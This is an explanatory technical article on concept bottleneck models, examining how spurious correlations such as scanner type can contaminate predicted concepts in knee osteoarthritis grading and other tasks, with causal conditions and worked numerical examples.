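# Concept bottleneck models and the assumption that concepts are free of spurious correlations

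## What a concept bottleneck model is and how shortcuts can enter it

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two steps. It first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "bone spur" in an X-ray or "black wing" in a photograph of a bird, and then predicts the final label from those concepts alone. Ordinary image classifiers predict the label directly from pixels, and their intermediate steps have no names that a doctor could check. A doctor using a concept bottleneck model can see which findings led to a diagnosis and correct any that are wrong.

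The design also seems to offer some protection against spurious correlations in the training data. Because the image can affect the diagnosis only through medical findings, the make of the scanner or the habits of one hospital should not influence the diagnosis, but only if the predicted findings are themselves free of such correlations. People who build these models seldom state or test that condition.

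*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the modern form of the model. Researchers had built similar systems for faces and animals by 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh and colleagues showed how to turn any such network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that trains each neuron to match its annotated concept.

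The leading example is grading knee osteoarthritis. The input x is an X-ray, the concepts c are findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label y is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate the severity of the disease. A concept predictor g maps the image to k concept values, and a label predictor f maps those values to a grade. The prediction is ŷ = f(g(x)), so f receives only the concept values, not the image itself. Training requires images with both concept annotations and labels, but at test time the model needs only the image.

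### Training and intervention

There are three ways to fit the two parts. L_Y is the loss for errors in the label, and L_C is the loss for errors in a concept. The index i runs over training examples and j runs over concepts.

- Independent training fits f to the annotated concepts by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ), and separately fits g to the images by minimising Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ). The two parts meet only at test time, when f receives predicted concepts in place of true ones.
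- Sequential training fits g in the same way, holds it fixed, and then fits f to its outputs by minimising Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ).
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)], where λ > 0 sets the price of a concept error.

As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network that ignores the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches the sequential model. In joint training, the label loss also shapes g, so any image feature that helps predict the label can affect the concept values, and only the concept loss limits this. Independent and sequential training fit g without the labels, which removes one incentive to learn shortcuts, but g can still learn them from concept annotations that happen to correlate with a hospital or scanner.

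An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with the true one at test time and recomputes the label. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the knee data, using the radiologists' annotations as the true values. Correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error of the predicted grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The independent model did best once all the concepts were corrected, as expected, since its f had trained on true values. Interventions can also make predictions worse, as they did slightly for a joint model with λ = 0.01, because its concept values had drifted from the concepts they were named after.

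An intervention changes a number inside the model but does not change the patient. Koh and colleagues say explicitly that a concept does not have to cause the label. In their example, swelling might be highly correlated with arthritis without causing it, and a bottleneck model could still use it to good effect. This position is reasonable when a model is used in the setting where it was trained, but riskier when it is used elsewhere.

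### The two original datasets

The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that followed people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. After filtering, the dataset has 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. No patient appears in both the training and the test set. Besides the grade, the study has annotations for 18 clinical findings. Koh and colleagues dropped eight that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten describe bone spurs, sclerosis (hardened bone) and joint space narrowing at different places in the knee.

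Apart from joint space narrowing, the study assessed these findings only in participants who reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset has zeros for everyone else, on the assumption that people without diagnosed arthritis did not show the findings. Eight of the ten concepts therefore partly reflect a participant's grading history, and any image feature that separates the healthy participants from the rest will help predict these concepts, even if it has nothing to do with bone.

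The second dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes-or-no attributes. The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker without birding expertise, and where one worker saw a red belly, another saw a reddish-brown one. Koh and colleagues cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

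The vote makes every concept a fixed function of the label, c = h(y), so the species determines all 112 concept values. A bird whose wing is out of view still has a wing colour in the training data, and a female gets the plumage that most photographs of her species show. The training labels therefore don't distinguish "this bird has black wings" from "this bird belongs to one of the species listed as black-winged". A concept predictor could score perfectly by recognising the species from any cue, including habitat, and reproducing the concepts listed for it. The knee data leave less room for this shortcut because two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

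Koh and colleagues' main results on held-out test data are below. The standard network has no concept layer, so they measured its concept errors by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to recover each concept from the network's internal activations.

| Model | Knee grade error (RMSE) | Bird species error | Knee concept error (RMSE) | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
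| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |

On the knee task, the sequential and joint bottleneck models beat the standard network, and the sequential one matched it with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the standard network did better, though joint training closed most of the gap. The low concept error on birds is a little less impressive given that an average attribute is absent about nine times as often as it is present, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be wrong only about 10% of the time.

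All of these figures are in-domain, meaning that the test images share their source with the training images, so they don't measure how well the models would do at another hospital. Koh and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a model that has learned spurious correlations can still have high concept accuracy if the validation set is skewed. They also tested models on bird images with changed backgrounds. The bottleneck models did better than the standard network, but Koh and colleagues cautioned that an arbitrary set of concepts won't necessarily make a model robust.

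### Later variants

Concept annotations are expensive, and few medical datasets have them. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore added the bottleneck to a network that was already trained. For each concept, they took 50 images with the concept and 50 without, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's internal representations of them. The classifier gives a direction that separates the two groups, and a new image's position along that direction is its value for the concept. A sparse linear model then predicts the label from these values. The example images can come from a different dataset. Using eight dermatological concepts learned from another dataset, the bottleneck separated malignant from benign skin lesions almost as well as the original network, with an area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) of 0.947 against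 0.963. On a second skin dataset it reached 0.736 against 0.821. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original network, which overstates the second result.

Annotation-free bottlenecks are trained without human concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts for each class and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well each concept fits each image. They then trained a bottleneck layer to follow those scores. The method scaled to ImageNet, a benchmark with more than a million photographs, where it used 4,505 concepts and reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the standard network. The quality of the scores depends on CLIP. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats labels from CLIP as noisy, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues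 found CLIP less reliable on specialised concepts such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in melanoma. *AnyBottle* (2026) does not need a list of words. It starts from an unsupervised pool of concepts, such as the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network's activations, and in each round adds the one that best explains the bottleneck's current failures.

Other variants give up the strict bottleneck. The reason is that concept lists are rarely complete: nobody can reliably tell a reptile without a concept for scales, to borrow an example from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A side channel makes up for the missing concepts by carrying further information from the image directly to the label predictor. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based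 Sidechannel Models*, write all such models in one form,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z),

where z is the content of the side channel and the sum runs over the values of c and z. Replacing z with something that does not depend on the image switches the channel off. The share of inputs on which the prediction stays the same after the switch measures how far the model can do without it. Debot and Marra found that models trained for accuracy alone relied heavily on the channel. For robustness the consequence is simple: with a side channel in place, a hospital's scanner can influence the diagnosis without touching any concept, and perfectly clean concepts no longer guarantee anything.

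### Shortcuts, and where they get in

The knee data are a good example of the problem. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to predict which clinical centre X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative came from. Koh and colleagues used the same type of network for knees. Koback and Hill's model was right more than 95% of the time. Patient demographics and outcomes also differed considerably between the centres.

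The centre in this case is a confound, a third factor that goes along with the label, or with a concept, in the data. It creates a spurious correlation between the look of one centre's images and the severity of arthritis, which holds in the training data but may not hold where doctors use the model. If a model grades knees partly by recognising the centre, it is using that feature as a shortcut. The shortcut stops working under a distribution shift, which happens here when the model moves to a hospital whose images or patients differ from those in the study. Koback and colleagues showed that the shortcut was available, but not that any grading model had used it.

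*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes spurious correlations created by the sampling process from those that exist in the world. If only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature, the correlation comes from sampling. But waterbirds really do spend more time on water than landbirds do, and a water background is spurious only because the task is to recognise the bird by its own features. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task and cannot be determined from statistics of the training data. The survey also recommends reserving the word "confounder" for a common cause of two variables, as statisticians do. Machine learning researchers often use the word more loosely, for any third factor that can serve as a shortcut, and this looser sense fits most experiments on concept bottlenecks.

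A shortcut can enter a strict bottleneck model through a concept's predictor or through the list of concepts. Both can happen with chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical images, lists the use of chest drains as a proxy for the disease among the documented cases. Suppose a bottleneck model for collapsed lungs has the concept "visible lung edge", a proper sign of the condition. If the concept predictor learns to raise that value whenever it finds a drain, the concept is contaminated, meaning that its name is medically relevant but its predictor responds partly or wholly to a shortcut. Now suppose the list of concepts includes "chest drain" itself. The concept predictor may detect drains without error, and the label predictor will give them a large weight because they occur with collapsed lungs in the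 training data. "Chest drain" is then a spurious concept, meaning that it is detected correctly but its link to the label fails elsewhere. Either model will miss patients who have not yet been treated, and they are the ones who most need a diagnosis.

In terms of f(g(x)), contamination is a fault in g, while a spurious concept is a fault in what f has learned. A doctor can repair a prediction by replacing a contaminated value with the true one, but this doesn't work for a spurious concept, whose value is already correct. Spurious concepts are easier to detect, because anyone who reads the weights of the label predictor can notice "chest drain" and object to it, whereas a contaminated "visible lung edge" looks normal.

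Concept contamination has been documented for as long as the modern model has existed. In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) studied concepts that are correlated with confounding information in the input and proposed a statistical correction. Sinha and Zhang (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that the training objective contains no signal that ties a concept to a particular area of the image. The loss rewards agreement with the annotation, wherever in the image the evidence comes from. In the knee data, this could affect the concepts as much as the grade. If one centre enrolled healthier participants, the look of its images would predict "no bone spurs" as well as the grade.

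*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) shows that a concept bottleneck model can rely on a spurious concept. In one task from the MetaShift benchmark, most training photographs of beds also contain cats, while the test photographs have dogs instead. When the experimenters set the "cat" concept to zero at test time, the accuracy on beds of a model with a linear label predictor fell to 0, so the model had depended on that concept to recognise beds. They did not retrain the model after the change, and a refitted label predictor might have recovered some of the loss from other concepts.

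Annotation-free methods can introduce spurious concepts by design. In one prompt, Oikarinen and colleagues asked GPT-3 for "the things most commonly seen around a {class}", which is close to asking for spurious concepts. For birds, they used only the prompt about important features. Their filters remove concepts that are too long, too similar to a class name or to one another, rare in the training images, or hard to project from the network. None of the filters checks whether a concept would still be associated with the class outside the training data.

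Espinosa Zarlenga warns against conflating leakage with shortcut learning. Leakage means that a concept's predicted values carry more information about the label than its true values do, or I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is mutual information. A correctly detected spurious concept has no leakage by this measure, and neither does a contaminated concept whose predicted values match the annotations on the training data, but both can fail when the data shift.

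## The assumption written as causal conditions

Checking whether a set of concepts is free of shortcuts requires an exact definition of what that means, which *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) provides. Its example is again knee osteoarthritis, with scanner type as the shortcut. Scanner type correlates with severity if people with mobility problems are more likely to be X-rayed with a mobile scanner.

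### The causal graph and its two conditions

In the graph, Y is the label (the diagnosis), X is the image and S is the shortcut (the scanner type). The image has a relevant part and an irrelevant part, and only changes to the relevant part change the label. The relevant part consists of C, the known concepts, and U, relevant concepts that nobody has listed. Wang and colleagues give an example of U from lung disease. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, a model learned that a "saber sheath trachea", a windpipe narrowed from side to side, helps to identify flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Most clinicians asked for useful findings would name over-inflated lungs but not the narrowed windpipe.

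Some links in the graph are causal and hold everywhere. C and U affect Y, and S affects only the irrelevant part of the image. The correlations between S and C, and possibly between S and U, hold in the training data but may vanish or reverse elsewhere. C excludes spurious concepts by definition. For example, adding a chest drain to an X-ray does not collapse the lung, so the drain belongs to the irrelevant part of the image even if a model detects it reliably.

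Wang and colleagues require two things of C:

- **Invariance.** C would not change if only S changed. A different scanner does not put a bone spur into a knee or take one away.
- **Redundancy.** S adds nothing about Y once C is known, or Y ⊥ S | C. Given the bone spurs and other findings, the type of scanner does not help to predict the severity of the arthritis.

A model that uses only C can still depend on the scanner indirectly if invariance fails. Without redundancy, using the scanner improves accuracy on the training data, so ordinary training will favour models that use it.

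The graph implies invariance but not redundancy. If S is correlated with U, the scanner type carries some information about the unlisted findings and therefore about the grade. For example, patients scanned on a mobile scanner are more likely to have poor mobility, and therefore more likely to have severe arthritis. Concept lists are usually incomplete, so redundancy can fail, which matters most for models with a side channel.

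The invariance condition is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues define C as the output of a function of the image, and that function is the concept predictor g under another name, so the condition formally covers g(X). But their illustration is about anatomy, for which the condition obviously holds. The number that a network computes for "bone spur" could still depend on the scanner.

### Counterfactual invariance and independence

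The invariance condition comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who worked mainly on text. They wanted to say exactly what is wrong with a model whose rating of a restaurant review changes when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Let X(s) be the input that would have resulted if S had been s and everything else had stayed the same. The concept predictor g is counterfactually invariant to S if

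g(X(s)) = g(X(s′))

for all values s and s′, apart from cases of probability zero. The condition concerns individual patients: the same knee at the same moment has to get the same concept values from either scanner.

Statistical independence, by contrast, compares groups of patients, and neither invariance nor independence guarantees the other. True bone spurs are invariant to the scanner, but they are correlated with it if patients with spurs tend to get the mobile one. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example of the opposite case that amounts to two coin flips. The outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. It has a 50% chance of being 1 whatever the first coin shows, so it is independent of that coin, but turning that coin over always changes the outcome. A spur detector would behave like this if the mobile scanner raised its value for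 half of the knees and lowered it by the same amount for the rest. Every patient's result would depend on the scanner, even though the two scanners would have the same average.

Fawkes and Evans also work out how little we can learn from the averages. With a yes-or-no outcome and a yes-or-no S, each case is one of four types: always 0, always 1, equal to S, or the opposite of S. Suppose the outcome is 0 with probability p under both values of S. The share of cases that S does not affect is then 1 − 2p + 2λ, where λ, the share that is always 0, can be anything from max(0, 2p − 1) to p. For p = 0.5, the unaffected share could be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the observed data. More generally, they show that no set of independences bounds the probability that an outcome stays the same when S changes.

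Veitch and colleagues accept that invariance can't be checked directly, because nobody observes the counterfactual inputs. They instead derive independence conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy, which depend on the direction of causation. If the label causes the input, predictions should be independent of S among cases with the same label. If the input causes the label and a common cause links the label to S, predictions should be independent of S across all cases taken together. A bone spur causes its trace on the X-ray, so the appropriate check for a spur detector is to compare its values across scanners among knees with a spur, and separately among knees without one.

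In practice, these patterns are more useful than Fawkes and Evans's result might suggest. When Veitch and colleagues penalised violations of the appropriate pattern during training, their text models became less sensitive to irrelevant edits, and accuracy fell less when the correlation changed. On product reviews where the label caused the text, the penalty meant for the other causal direction made the model more sensitive to these edits.

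All of these checks need a record of S for each case. Testing redundancy needs one too, because it means comparing the labels of patients who have the same findings but different scanners. This is why Wang and colleagues write that neither condition is testable without knowing S. But S is often unknown, as *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out. Toolkits for finding shortcuts usually start from named attributes. The clinical tests in *SHORTKIT-ML* covered sex, age and race. Three of its 13 detection methods reported a shortcut every time on data that contained none.

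Testing a factor's effect is much easier when someone can name the factor and change it. *Biomarkers in axial spondyloarthritis diagnosis*, a review, describes a test of a commercial tool for grading knee osteoarthritis that was cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The testers flipped images horizontally, which should not affect the grade, and found 13.6% non-uniformity between left and right knees of the same patient. They didn't need counterfactual patients because flipping an image is easy, unlike changing the scanner after the image has been taken.

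Even fully invariant predictions, which don't depend on S, can be wrong for other reasons. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is also the best invariant predictor after the shift, provided that the causal structure and the overall frequency of each label stay the same. When the input causes the label, the proof also requires some further conditions. A predictor that isn't invariant may still have lower error in a particular hospital.

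### A regression with a perfect shortcut

Wang and colleagues use a small linear example to show how a shortcut gets into an ordinary model. The input contains C, S and U as separate numbers, the label is Y = C + U, and C and S are equal throughout the training data. Least squares then gives

Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS

for any value of t. Because S = C in training, the terms with t cancel and every one of these predictors is exactly right. The training data cannot distinguish t = 0, which ignores the scanner, from t = 1, which ignores the concept.

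The choice therefore depends on the fitting method. A common default is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also reaches if it starts from zero. That sum is (1 − t)² + 1 + t². Its derivative, −2(1 − t) + 2t, is zero at t = 0.5, so the scanner gets half the weight that belongs to the concept. When C and S differ, the prediction is off by t(S − C), or half the gap between them.

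A bottleneck that receives only the true C avoids this error because S is not among its inputs, but it also loses U. If C and U are correlated, its weight on C is biased however much data there is, because C partly stands in for the missing U. Wang and colleagues' remedy, the concept credible model, adds a second component that can learn U from the image. One version fits the bottleneck first and then fits the second component to the remaining error, which in the example is U minus its average. If U is independent of S, the scanner cannot help predict that error, so its weight is zero. If U and S are correlated, the second component can reintroduce the shortcut, so the other version penalises weight on anything outside C more heavily than weight on C. Both versions assume that C is clean.

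The same algebra applies one step earlier, to the concept predictor. Wang and colleagues do not make this argument, and what follows is an addition to theirs. Suppose that C is now the true state of the bone spur, that the annotators record it correctly, and that the image reveals both C and S. If C = S throughout training, then every predictor of the form

g(X) = (1 − a)C + aS

has a concept error of zero, whatever the value of a. It also has zero error on held-out images from the same source. Where the spur and the scanner part, it errs by a(S − C), which for yes-or-no values is an error of size a. The smallest weights are again an even split, a = 0.5. Such a predictor gives a value of 0.5 to a knee with a spur on the fixed scanner and also to a healthy knee on the mobile scanner, so in exactly the cases that break the training pattern it can't tell a spur from its absence.

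The error then passes to the label. Predicted and annotated concepts agree on every training image, so independent and sequential training fit the same label predictor. With Y = C + U and U independent of C, that predictor gives the concept a weight of 1, and the predicted label is off by a(S − C). At a = 0.5 this equals the ordinary regression's error at t = 0.5, so the bottleneck adds no protection against the scanner despite its perfect concept accuracy in training.

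This version of the argument requires the perfect correlation. As Wang and colleagues point out, the ambiguity disappears in a linear model once S is no longer an exact combination of the other inputs. But real images don't contain C as a clean number. A small bone spur can be hard to see while the look of a scanner is easy to recognise, and in that case a strong but imperfect correlation is enough to cause the same problem.

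### One thousand X-rays

Imagine 1,000 X-rays, 500 with a bone spur and 500 without. A mobile scanner took 450 of the images with a spur and 50 of those without, and a fixed scanner took the rest. A "bone spur" detector has learned to rely only on which scanner took the image, so it predicts "spur" for every mobile image. The table shows how it does on these images and on two other sets of 1,000.

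| Setting | Spur, mobile | Spur, fixed | No spur, mobile | No spur, fixed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link as in training | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 900 |
| Scanner and spur unrelated | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Link reversed | 50 | 450 | 450 | 50 | 100 |

The detector correctly classifies mobile images with spurs and fixed images without them, so its accuracy is the sum of the first and fourth columns. In-domain, this is 90%, which most people would accept as good concept accuracy. But its accuracy on its worst subgroup (worst-group accuracy) is zero in all three settings, because it misses every spur on the fixed scanner.

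A detector that looks for the spur itself and is right 85% of the time on either scanner would get 850 right in every setting. On the training distribution, it would be less accurate than the detector that reads the scanner. Combining the two cues wouldn't help there, because the best predictor using both gives exactly the same yes-or-no answers as one that reads only the scanner. Among the 500 mobile images, the detector that looks for the spur would report no spur in about 110, but 67 or 68 of those would have one, because spurs are so common on that scanner. The most accurate answer for those images is therefore still "spur". On the fixed scanner, the same calculation in reverse makes "no spur" the most accurate answer even when the detector reports one.

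Suppose that none of these knees has a narrowed joint space and that the label predictor applies the Kellgren-Lawrence criteria perfectly. *Circulating IL-10 is compromised in patients predisposed to developing and in patients with severe knee osteoarthritis* gives a version of the criteria in which a knee with neither spurs nor narrowing has grade 0, and a knee with a definite spur but no narrowing has grade 2, or mild osteoarthritis. Each concept error therefore changes the grade by two. The root mean square error of the grade is 0.63 in the training setting, 1.41 where scanner and spur are unrelated, and 1.90 where the link is reversed. In the unrelated setting, the model misses mild osteoarthritis in 250 patients and diagnoses it in 250 healthy ones.

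If C means the spur itself, both of Wang and colleagues' conditions hold in this example. Using the other scanner would not change whether a knee has a spur, and the spur alone determines the grade, so the scanner adds no information about the grade. Yet the model gets 900 of the 1,000 grades wrong when the link is reversed. Invariance fails only for the predicted value g(X), which the label predictor uses.

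If the scanner used for each image had been recorded, it would have been immediately clear that the detector's output depends on the scanner. Among the training knees with a spur, the detector predicts "spur" for all 450 from the mobile scanner and for none of the 50 from the fixed one.

### When the annotations are confounded too

So far we have assumed that the annotators make no mistakes. Bahadori and Heckerman studied a confounder that affects both the image and the annotations. An annotator of one of their bird photographs marked a pelagic cormorant's back and upper tail as definitely green, apparently because of the photograph's colour and reflections. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the averages for that species are only 0.12 for a green back and 0.07 for a green upper tail.

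Their graph runs from the label to the concepts and then to the image, since a bird's species determines its features and the features appear in the photograph. The annotated concepts are

c = d + b(u), with d = r(y) + noise,

where d stands for the unconfounded concepts, r(y) is the part that the label determines, and b(u) is the effect of the confounder u. The image depends on d, on u, and directly on the label, which allows for incomplete concept lists. The crucial assumption is that u is independent of y. Averaging the annotations over all cases with the same label then gives

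E[c | y] = r(y) + constant,

and the confounder drops out. Economists call a variable used in this way an instrument: it is related to the quantity of interest but not to the confounder. The procedure has three main steps:

1. Estimate the average annotation for each label, which for birds is the mean score of each attribute within a species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the images, in place of the original annotations.
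3. Fit the label predictor to the network's outputs, taking into account how uncertain the network is about each concept.

On synthetic data with known true concepts, the ordinary method stayed biased even with more data, and the debiased concepts were closer to the true ones. When the confounder's influence was orthogonal to the label's, the debiased concepts matched the true ones nearly perfectly as the sample grew.

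On the bird photographs, Bahadori and Heckerman found that 112 of the 312 attributes were easier to predict from the image than from the species, which they took as a sign of noise or confounding. The ten attributes with the largest difference were all colours. Debiasing raised the average rank correlation between concept predictions from the image and those from the species from 0.406 to 0.508. That gain is weak evidence, because the method trains the network on the species averages and the correlation measures agreement with them. The improvement in species prediction is stronger evidence. The true species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. But the test photographs came from the same collection as the training ones, so the result doesn't show that the model would stay accurate if the backgrounds changed.

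The method also does not handle the kind of shortcut that matters most here, in which the confounder is linked to the label, as a scanner may be linked to a diagnosis. The average then becomes r(y) + E[b(u) | y], and the last term changes with the label and no longer cancels. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, the procedure would change nothing, because every knee with grade 2 has a spur and every knee with grade 0 has none. Averaging by grade returns the original annotations, and the detector that reads the scanner still scores 900.

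The completeness of a set of concepts measures how much of the achievable accuracy they can recover. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that debiased concepts may never be fully complete, because the image may contain further information about the label that comes from spurious correlations. So when a bottleneck has lower in-domain accuracy than a standard network, some of the gap may come from excluding those correlations rather than from a defect in the concepts.

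### The defence from medical knowledge

Wang and colleagues respond to the problem of testing by saying that in practice one can trust established domain knowledge, such as risk factors for a disease, not to encode shortcuts. This is reasonable for the findings themselves. Kellgren and Lawrence published their grading scale in 1957, so its use of bone spurs does not come from a chance pattern in a modern training set.

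The defence is weaker for findings as radiologists record them, because the way an image is taken can change what it shows. *Should all elective knee radiographs requested by general practitioners be performed weight-bearing?* (Chen, Balogun-Lynch and colleagues, 2014) studied 56 patients who had a knee X-ray without bearing weight and a second one standing up. A radiologist graded joint space narrowing as more severe on the standing images (p = 0.035). Most other signs of arthritis showed the same tendency, but the differences were not statistically significant. The radiologist knew which images were which, and the two X-rays could be taken up to a year apart, so expectation or worsening disease may explain part of the difference.

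Musa, Shamsuddin-Perisamy and colleagues (2025), in *The Difference in Supine versus Standing Plain Radiograph of the Knee*, took both images in the same setting to avoid the delay. Across 75 samples, the gap on the inner side of the knee was about a third smaller when the patient stood. Weight presses the bones together, so the recorded concept "joint space narrowing" varies with the patient's position. Hospitals differ in whether they routinely take standing images. Of the 35 London radiology departments that Chen and colleagues telephoned, 19 had a protocol for doing so. Position may also be correlated with severity, since patients with the worst mobility are the least able to stand. A concept predictor that matched the radiologists perfectly would reproduce the effect of position, along with any correlation between position and hospital or severity.

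The problem also occurs with chest X-rays, where "enlarged heart" is an established finding. *Limitations of cardiothoracic ratio derived from chest radiographs* explains that the heart looks bigger than it is when the patient lies down or the beam enters from the front.

Even a sound finding with accurate annotations can become a contaminated concept, and medical knowledge about the finding does not prevent this. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a detector that takes a blue background as evidence of wings because the two always appear together. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that linear concept classifiers, the kind that post-hoc bottlenecks use, often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that only correlate with the concept.

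Wang and colleagues have a better version of the defence, based on where the predictor comes from. Developers can train g on a related task or dataset, and then they only need to know that the shortcut in the main task is unlikely to be a shortcut in the other one. In the example of the 1,000 X-rays, if the detector had been trained on data where scanner and spur were unrelated, using the scanner would not have improved its predictions during training. Developers don't need full knowledge of S for this, but they still need some idea of what the shortcut might be. In their main experiment on birds, Wang and colleagues knew the shortcut because they had planted it, and they trained the concept predictor on images without it so that the invariance condition would hold.

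## Why high concept accuracy does not prove that a concept was learned

The usual evidence that a bottleneck model has learned its concepts is its concept accuracy on held-out data. Koh and colleagues rely on it to justify interventions. Correcting a "bone spur" value makes sense only if the value tracks real bone spurs, and they propose using a validation set to estimate how closely it does. A footnote qualifies this proposal for skewed validation sets, which they present as one of "the usual caveats of measuring accuracy". Ordinary data splitting can cause this skew, because a random split of a single collection gives the validation set the same correlations as the training set. Koh and colleagues also write that predicted and true concepts align if accuracy is perfect "across all possible inputs", which is far more than any validation set covers.

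### Predicting one concept from another

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, prove that a predictor can be accurate without using any evidence of the concept itself. Suppose that a model already predicts some concepts perfectly and that concept j is not one of them. Consider rules of the form "if known concept i has the value r, then concept j has the value q". The theorem requires s different rules of this kind, each with

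P(cⱼ = q | cᵢ = r) ≥ 1 − α and P(cᵢ = r) ≥ β.

So a rule fails in at most a share α of the cases where it applies, and it applies to at least a share β of all cases. The theorem concludes that some predictor of j, using only the known concepts, has an error of

P(ĉⱼ ≠ cⱼ) ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ.

If the model predicts the other concepts with an error of up to δ, the bound rises by δ. The proof constructs a predictor that goes through the rules in order, follows the first one that applies, and outputs "absent" if none does. The first term of the bound covers rules that fail, and the second covers cases where no rule applies.

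Raman and colleagues illustrate this with fruit. If a dataset has cherries but no strawberries, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together. A less extreme dataset might have 1,000 photographs, 882 of cherries, 18 of strawberries, 60 of bananas and 40 of limes. Of the 900 red fruits, 882 are circular, so the rule "if red, then circular" has α = 0.02 and β = 0.9. With this one rule, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.12. A predictor that labels a fruit circular exactly when it is red is wrong only about the strawberries and the limes, so its actual error is 0.058. Its concept accuracy for "circular fruit" is 94.2%, even though it ignores shape.

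More rules make the bound tighter. With α = 0.02 and β = 0.5, one rule gives a useless bound of 0.52, while five give 0.051. But the theorem as stated is too strong when there are several rules, because the proof multiplies probabilities as if the known concepts were independent. Suppose three known concepts are exact duplicates, each present in half of the images. Concept j is present whenever they are, and in a random half of the other images. Then α = 0, β = 0.5 and s = 3, so the error should be at most 0.125. But j can't be predicted from the known concepts in the half of the images without the duplicates, so any predictor based on them will be wrong at least 25% of the time overall. The version with one rule doesn't require independence, and it is enough for the fruit example.

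The theorem shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. However, the proof doesn't require i to be on the list of concepts, so i can be any feature that a network can read from the image, including the type of scanner. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, a network could predict a spur whenever the scanner is mobile and no spur whenever it is fixed. Each rule fails in 10% of the cases it covers, and one of them always applies, so following them gives the same 900 correct answers as before.

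Held-out data from the same source are a poor way to tell whether a predictor learned the concept or a feature correlated with it. In a dataset with only cherries, a predictor that uses colour and one that uses shape give the same answer for every photograph, so no held-out sample, however large, can distinguish them. If two predictors instead disagree on a share ε of images, a sample of n images will include no disagreements with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is 37%. Even when the sample includes some disagreements, they hardly affect the average accuracy.

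If the colour-based predictor were tested on a hundred photographs of strawberries, it would label every strawberry circular, which would show that it hadn't learned the concept. Data that break a correlation can therefore refute the claim that a model has learned a concept, but passing such a test doesn't prove the claim. A predictor that relied on the glossy skin of cherries might correctly label strawberries as not circular, and detecting its reliance on gloss would require photographs of glossy fruit that isn't round.

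### Changing parts of the image that should not matter

Raman and colleagues also ran experiments on trained models. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, and tested whether changing pixels outside it affects the prediction. Their artificial images have up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square chosen independently of the others, so there are no correlations to exploit. Networks with three to seven layers all reached perfect concept and label accuracy. The researchers then searched for the change outside the local region that moved each concept prediction the most. The average shift was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and over 0.9 for the seven-layer networks.

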